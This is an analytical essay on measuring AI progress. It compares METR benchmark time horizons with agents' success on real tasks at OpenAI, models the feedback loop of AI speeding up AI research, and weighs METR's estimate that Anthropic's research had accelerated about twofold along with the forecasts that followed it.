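Even those figures may be too high, because nobody measured them directly. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to the 50% horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours and a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's would have a 50% horizon of almost 300 hours. Few tasks in METR's suite are even a tenth as long, so METR can't confirm a horizon of that length.

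METR's own measurements lead to a lower estimate. Its 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes in November 2025. To reach 26.7 hours by 1 September 2026, the horizon would have had to double every 48 days. If it had doubled every 89 to 131 days, it would have reached two to four hours, which is 10 to 20 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. This estimate could be too low, because it starts from a single model whose 80% horizon was low relative to its 50% horizon. But it suggests that much of the 133-fold gap comes from the conversion.

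Errors in the index are too small to explain the rest. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, and each doubling is roughly five index points, so the models' scores would have to be about 25 points too high. The usual uncertainty for a frontier model is about three points.

### Tasks that nobody could have finished

One objection Naam addresses is about impossible tasks. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. METR selects tasks that people can complete, so its tests leave out impossible tasks like these.

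Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of assignments are impossible. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the slope of OpenAI's October curve, that makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. If 20% or more of assignments were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

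Nobody has published the share of impossible assignments at either company, so the size of this effect is unknown. OpenAI's highest rate in the table above is just under 80%, for monitoring training runs. Impossible assignments could be keeping that rate below 100%, but so could careless mistakes by agents on easy work.

OpenAI's standard for success is also strict in that an agent fails if a person has to step in, even when the work turns out well. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. At that rate, if agents completed 20% of tasks unaided, they would complete more than 40% when tasks done with help are included. A new employee who asks two questions during a day's work would also fail by this standard. METR's tasks avoid the problem because their instructions are supposed to contain everything the agent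 needs.

The hours may not be comparable either. OpenAI's times are estimates, and so are METR's for most of its longest tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the code and needs a third of the time a contractor would, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic is simply far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic's models set several of METR's recent records, and neither OpenAI's data nor Google's covers them. But Claude Fable 5 was less than one index point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in June, which would make its horizon only about 12% longer. Anthropic could have a larger lead on long agent tasks than the index shows, but it hasn't published the success rates needed to check. Its main public measure, the share of research work that Claude leads, is less strict than OpenAI's measure of unaided success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents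 finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that leading means doing most of a task under human supervision.

These problems make the size of the gap very uncertain. If the trend from Opus 4.5 is right, the gap is at most about 20-fold, and impossible tasks and different units could account for much of it. There is better evidence that agents at both companies are far less dependable on real assignments than a reader of METR's chart would expect.

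### A gap in level or a gap in growth

If benchmark horizons stay 33 times as long as those on real work, and both double every 131 days, horizons on real work are about 22 months behind but grow just as fast.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If that continued, extrapolating METR's chart would mislead readers about the future as well as the present.

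Four months is a short time for measuring this. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 80% horizon should nearly double between June and October. If success falls with task length as steeply as in OpenAI's October data, success on twelve-minute tasks would rise from about 72% to 80%. A modest change in what researchers delegate, or a change in how the AI judge scores short tasks, could hide an improvement of eight percentage points.

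The longer period from March to October provides some evidence that the gap is growing. According to the same Russian article, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the benchmark horizon would have grown about 3.8-fold over those seven months. The implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of about 1.4. For the 80% horizon, the gap widened by a factor of 2.9.

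At the 50% level, performance on real work improved about three-quarters as fast as performance on the benchmarks, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is still exponential growth, and the figure could rise or fall once the effect of delegation is known. Naam has a stronger case at the 80% level, which matters more for routine work that nobody checks, although the evidence there comes from a less reliable part of the curve.

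### From finished tasks to time saved

An agent that fails half of the time can still be valuable. It depends on how long the user spends giving instructions and checking the result. Suppose a task takes a person time $T$, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing and checking it takes time $c$. If the person has to do the whole task again after a failure, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

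so the agent saves time only when $c$ is less than $pT$.

On a three-hour task where instructing and checking the agent takes an hour, the user would need 199 minutes on average at March's 23% success rate, 19 more than without the agent. At October's 46%, the user would need 157 minutes and save 23. A steadily improving agent can therefore save no time for a long period and then become useful within months. The same agent can also help one person and slow down another who takes longer to check its work.

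METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is the best-known case of AI tools slowing people down. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks in their open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact they took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and repairing the rest. They also knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help.

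METR then started a larger trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In about a year, the estimate for the returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, as the formula would predict for agents passing the break-even point.

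The trial also shows why enthusiasm is weak evidence of time saved, since METR's developers sincerely misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months, or 30% of its computing in a separate question. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These are strong preferences from people who know the tools well, but nobody actually had to give up a colleague.

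Faster coding also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to release software and agents make it three times as fast, the release takes 73% of the time it did before. Even if coding were instant, the release would take 60% as long, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it with users and get approval. OpenAI expects the same in its research, with people spending a growing share of their effort on the work that agents do worst.

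### Research without a clear target

AI agents' results are weakest on work in which success is hardest to define. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on such work in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write out their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

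The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They ran AI reviews of their own drafts, which found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but they mostly added caveats instead of fixing them.

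Two papers can't establish a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the logs show how the agents worked, which a pass rate doesn't. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unused and hours remaining, although the researchers had encouraged the agents to use both. A larger budget would not have helped, and neither would a faster model that behaved the same way.

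### Adoption and profits

Most organisations are much further than OpenAI from using agents well. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The study comes from OpenAI, and two of its academic authors were paid contractors, but the comparison is useful because both groups use the same product. Much of the difference must come from training, data access, rules, habits and the kind of work people do.

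Surveys of AI adoption are sensitive to wording. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and asked instead whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from about one in ten to about one in six, and much of that rise came from the new question. A yes can also mean anything from an employee occasionally drafting emails with a chatbot to a company having rebuilt a department around agents.

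More organisations use AI than report any effect on profit. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it under 5%. The AI100 panel found no sign that AI had affected company returns. Profit is a late and indirect measure of whether AI makes workers more productive, though. A firm pays for software and retraining before it sees any savings, and if its competitors adopt the same tools, it may have to pass most of the gain on to customers through lower prices.

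### When a lag points to a limit

Slow adoption and weak models can produce the same disappointing figures, but other evidence can help distinguish them. If adoption is slow, a model should become more useful in the months after its release, as people learn to instruct it and connect it to their data. If the model is weak, experienced users with good access should run into the same failures as everyone else.

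OpenAI's researchers come close to that second group. They help design the models and have early access to them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Agents completed only 25% of the inference and serving tasks without help. Poor user training or a tight budget is unlikely to explain that result, so it is better evidence of a limit in the models than any survey of ordinary firms.

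Such a limit need not be permanent, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a way to track changes in one. METR compares how much a person and an agent each have to spend to get the same improvement. The budget at which they cost the same is the agent's *expenditure horizon*. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that making training 1% faster costs humans about $2,500, an uncertain figure based on interviews and an AI's estimates of the work involved. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. The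 highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300.

Spending more would not have helped the two older models, so they had reached a limit rather than just fallen behind. The newer models got only slightly past that limit, and they started from a record that people had already improved 77 times. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

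## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research

The agents that made the speedrun's training 1% to 1.5% faster improved a process that produces AI. Such feedback is common. Engineers design chips on computers, and better chips make better computers, yet chip speeds have never shown runaway growth. Progress compounds in the strict sense only if AI raises the rate at which AI improves, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

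*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a single step as a "recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires every system in the line to produce such a gain when it helps build the next one.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research that gets harder in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With $R$ for research effort, it is

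$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ is the amount it gains per year. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

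If $\beta$ is positive and effort stays constant, growth slows as $A$ rises. Growth holds steady only if effort keeps growing, in which case the return to research is $g_A / g_R = \lambda/\beta$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The return would then be 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort.

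AI turns this into a loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort. The strength of the loop is

$$k = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times u \times s$$

$u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and $s$ is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues put $s$ at roughly 6.5. If $k$ is above 1, progress speeds up even without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If $k$ is below 1, AI's help doesn't make up for the rising difficulty, and growth fades once people and chips stop increasing.

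If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when each ECI point adds more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers estimated this spring that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit was close to zero, and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, which puts $k$ at 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point probably added more than the last, so the current value could be higher. They don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

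### What a weak loop can do

A loop with $k$ below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal while people and compute keep growing. Each gain leads to a further gain $k$ times its size, which leads to another $k^2$ times the size of the original, and so on. In this model, capabilities eventually grow $1/(1-k)$ times as fast as they would have without AI's help.

| Loop strength $k$ | Eventual pace, relative to no help from AI |
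|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1x |
| 0.2 | 1.25x |
| 0.4 | 1.7x |
| 0.56 | 2.3x |
| 0.9 | 10x |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

A doubled pace therefore doesn't prove that progress has become self-sustaining. If investment keeps growing, a feedback loop half as strong as self-sustaining progress requires is enough to double the pace. But the closer $k$ gets to 1, the more a small increase matters. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 12.5% to the pace, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

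### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of released models, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

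The limit is less strict if good judgement can replace some experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. Nobody knows how many experiments judgement can replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and compute prices, but it was inconclusive.

Growth in code output gives a hint about bottlenecks in AI research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what that implies for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a common economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the output. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, it would make no sense to write more than twice as much code, so Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence against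 one. This reasoning assumes that the new code is as concise and useful as the old. One reader objected that easier coding may just let a team test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Training compute could be a constraint too. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been much faster at large scale than at small scale. If new methods help mainly in bigger training runs, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that their company doesn't yet have enough compute to use. Another possible explanation for the evidence is that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. In that case, they might find different methods if that growth stopped.

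### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. It also shared data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute in each area and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

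Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

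The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. An earlier calculation by Anthropic shows how much the result can depend on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a speed-up of 1.86x if the faster trend begins at Opus 4.5, 2.0x if it begins at Sonnet 4.5, and 4.28x if it begins at Opus 4.6. Starting at Opus 4.6 leaves so little time afterward that one strong model produces a slope of 67 points a year.

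When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4x figure fits better with Epoch AI's record of the best public models, which shows no clear second acceleration after 2024. A company that starts behind the best models can improve twice as fast for a year without speeding up the record much, because part of its progress is just catching up.

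METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady exponential growth in compute raises scores in a straight line, so compute could explain a doubled pace only if its own growth had sped up. METR could check that against Anthropic's figures. The forum post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that a scale-up of training compute probably contributed to the jump at Mythos Preview. Both can be true, because one unusually large run after several modest ones can still fit a steady long-run trend.

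METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it too.

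Outsiders can therefore check the scores of released models, but not the finding about compute or METR's judgement of how much AI contributed. Even the people who saw all the evidence disagreed about it. METR says much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

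METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI part of a 1.9x pace is then

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

so AI on its own would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The table shows how much this depends on the two inputs.

| Overall pace | AI's part, if its share is 50% | AI's part, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
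| 1.4x | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3.0x | 2.00x | 2.60x |

The calculation also combines figures from two different periods. The 1.9x is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is a guess about October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had already interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. If AI's share grew from little to 80% over the year, its average contribution was below 1.7x, though its contribution by October could have been larger.

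There are other reasons for caution about the 80%. The pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024, when AI could do little research, because developers had found a new training method, so a doubled pace isn't by itself a sign that AI is doing the work. nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 to large-scale reinforcement learning, an explanation that doesn't depend on AI's help either. OpenAI's Pachocki credited automation with only a smaller part of his company's gains in pretraining.

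In METR's favour, its staff had access to interviews, usage data and training records that would help tell these causes apart. They also had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

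If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by much more than 1.7x for overall progress to speed up by 1.7x. In the earlier illustration, training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3x. If compute growth stays at 5x, making overall progress 1.72 times as fast requires efficiency to grow about 21x a year, which is 2.8 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

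### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

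The plausible range is 1.3x to 3x, so no one can say whether the company's speed-up was above or below 2x. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed it. In September, between the two reports, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in the Opus 5.5 system card, according to Mowshowitz. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks of METR's.

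Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was about to sell shares, and fast progress attracts investors, but crossing the threshold would bring new obligations and more criticism.

Anthropic's staff give much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity doesn't measure how fast the company as a whole is moving.

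Even if AI really made every researcher 12 times as productive, that would be compatible with METR's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In their framework, an input's share of spending shows how much research effort depends on it, so the 12x gain would raise effort by a factor of $12^{1/3}$, or 2.3. If algorithms then improved 2.3 times as fast while compute grew as before, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. By the same calculation, making researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by 8%.

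Surveys elsewhere found smaller effects. In May, METR (2026) reported that technical workers put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4x to 2x, and the change in speed at 3x. The two figures may differ because people got faster mainly at less valuable tasks. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

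Developers also publish indices of how much research they have automated. In September, Anthropic published ratings by Claude models, which put the share of its AI research that Claude led at less than 1% for February and 26% for August. That share doesn't show how much faster the research went. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people, which an index of work that Claude leads would largely exclude. Benjamin Todd nevertheless extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

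OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase is in the company's research input, so it raises $R$ in the growth equation. If efficiency did not grow faster in response, that would be evidence of falling returns.

### From 1.7x to forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also derive a 1.7x speed-up from AI, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI.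 In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They use several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (its judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
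| Extrapolation of the research benefit per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. The group also openly discusses a problem with the full model. Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November at under 4%. An uncertain measurement then showed a speed-up that large, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong.

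Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially saw a 4% chance that the speed-up was real should raise that to about 14% after seeing the report. If METR would make that mistake just 5% of the time, they should raise it to 40%. Lifland and colleagues trust METR much more than their old model. They may be right, but their new dates depend heavily on an assessment whose best evidence outsiders can't see.

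Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had argued the opposite on 27 September. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. But he sees no sign of acceleration, and argues that research is getting harder and that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. On this view, AI lets researchers do more but hasn't made models improve faster. He estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

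Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so the two estimates are comparable. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means $k$ is 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues. Each ECI point would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the eventual pace would be at most 1.25 times what it would be without AI. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7x and the pace stays there, $k$ is about 0.4. The loop would then be two to four times as strong as Naam calculated, but less than half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself.

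Naam wrote before METR's report, but one of his objections applies to it. The AECI measures performance on tasks that a program can check. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen. AI might quickly get better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, and the loop could run on those alone, while broader abilities that matter to the economy improve no faster. METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

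### A lasting change or a one-time step

New tools can speed up progress for a while without any compounding. Suppose coding agents multiply research effort by 2.8 once and then stop getting better. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, effort otherwise triples every year, and there is no further feedback, the growth equation gives about 5 extra ECI points in the first year, 1 in the second and almost none after that. The gain fades because researchers quickly use up the ideas that the new tools put within reach, and the next ones are harder.

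One year of data isn't enough to distinguish this from a permanent change. The hypothetical cases below all start from a pace of 7 points per half-year and gain 28 points in the first year.

| Half-year | One-time step | New steady pace | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 40 |

Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's released models are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but he thinks the three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October, rule that out. Those models are some evidence of a faster rate of progress, but the evidence comes from one company over a few months, on tests that may be too easy for the newest models.

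AI's effect on the pace of progress also depends on which kinds of work it speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of training until another part limits further gains. If two parts each take half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold gain in the same part adds only 9%. Some parts, such as chip utilisation, also have a ceiling. The kernels that raise utilisation are easy to check, so AI may well improve them first. A lasting acceleration would require AI to help with harder parts too, such as designing new architectures. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

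A slowdown in compute growth would provide a stronger test. If training compute grew more slowly for two years and capability scores kept rising at the faster pace, algorithmic efficiency would have to be growing faster. Outsiders would need to know the training compute of models released since 2024 to measure this directly, and developers mostly keep that secret. Cunningham and colleagues also ask developers to publish how their research spending divides among people, experiments and AI agents. An easier proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would barely help, a large supply of automated researchers wouldn't help much either.

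Developers could also test the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* by giving successive models the same research problem, starting point and budget. METR's speedrun experiment worked roughly this way, and the 2026 models beat the 2025 models. To show compounding, developers would then have to build each winning model's improvements into the next model and find that the next model makes larger gains, or equal gains on a smaller budget, several times in a row.

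## Weighing the indicators together

No developer has published such a chain of models, so anyone choosing between the two readings has to combine indirect evidence. They do best to start before looking at any data, by writing down one question with a date in it, choosing the indicators, and fixing the starting point of each trend. They can then rate the indicators, group those that share evidence, and ask how much more likely each group's result would be if the answer were yes than if it were no.

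### Six ratings for each indicator

The most basic distinction is between indicators that measure capability and those that measure inputs to it. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% from September to October. This shows how much AI went into the company's research, but not what the research produced. A capability measure can also be too broad for the question. Jaeho Lee splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone asking how soon AI will speed up AI research should probably give the software score more weight.

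An indicator also needs room to rise. METR's January task suite had almost none left by May, and adding longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can share a month of software work but can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and a longer time horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that splitting projects up this way would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

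Scores from even the best indices are hard to compare over time. Fable 5.1's score was 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in an Epoch newsletter in October. Epoch has also changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. That is an improvement, but scores from the old and new methods may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

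Delay matters because two indicators published in the same month can describe different years. Companies order chips before they train models on them, and earn revenue from those models afterward. Who did the measuring also matters, since developers have the best data and the most to gain from how people interpret it. People most often forget the last rating, which is independence from the other indicators.

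The ratings below are judgements as of late November 2026.

| Indicator | Capability or input? | Room left | Comparable over time? | Timing relative to models | Who measures it | Shares evidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Input | Moderate | Yes, at equal precision | 1–2 years before | Outside researchers | Computing capacity |
| Computing capacity | Input | Limited by money, power and chip supply | Mostly | About a year before | Outside analysts | Chip performance per dollar |
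| Pretraining log-perplexity | In between | Unknown, like its floor | With the same text and tokenizer | Before release | Developers | Computing capacity |
| Cost per successful task | Capability per dollar | Large | At equal scores | After release | Outside researchers | Time horizon |
| Single benchmark | Capability | Usually 1–3 years | With the same questions and harness | At release | Developers and outsiders | ECI |
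| ECI | Capability | Large, if harder tests keep coming | Within one edition | Soon after release | Outside researchers | Benchmarks, time horizon, research speed-up |
| METR time horizon | Capability | Almost none on the January suite | Within one suite | Weeks or months after | Outside researchers | ECI |
| Success on real assignments | Capability in use | Large | Poorly, as people delegate different work | Months after | Mostly developers | Little |
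| Randomised trials | Effect on work | Large | Within one trial | Months after | Outside researchers | Little |
| Research speed-up at a developer | Effect on research | Large | Poorly | Months after | Developers, sometimes with outside access | ECI |
| Revenue | Use | Large | Yes | Months after | Company accounts | Little |

### Why agreement can mislead

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the speed-up at Anthropic all suggest fast progress in 2026, but they are not independent measures. METR's figure of 1.9x for Anthropic comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The ECI and METR's tasks also both lean towards programming and other work that a program can grade. A training method that suits this kind of work would raise all three numbers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

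Commentary can also make one finding look like several. The Indian Express, Mowshowitz and Rodriguez (in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*) all discuss the same METR study, adding arguments but no new measurements. Rodriguez argues, for instance, that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. That argument is open to doubt, because the faster pace that reasoning models brought in 2024 has lasted two years.

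If $n$ equally precise indicators have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three indicators and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.15. The second and third add very little.

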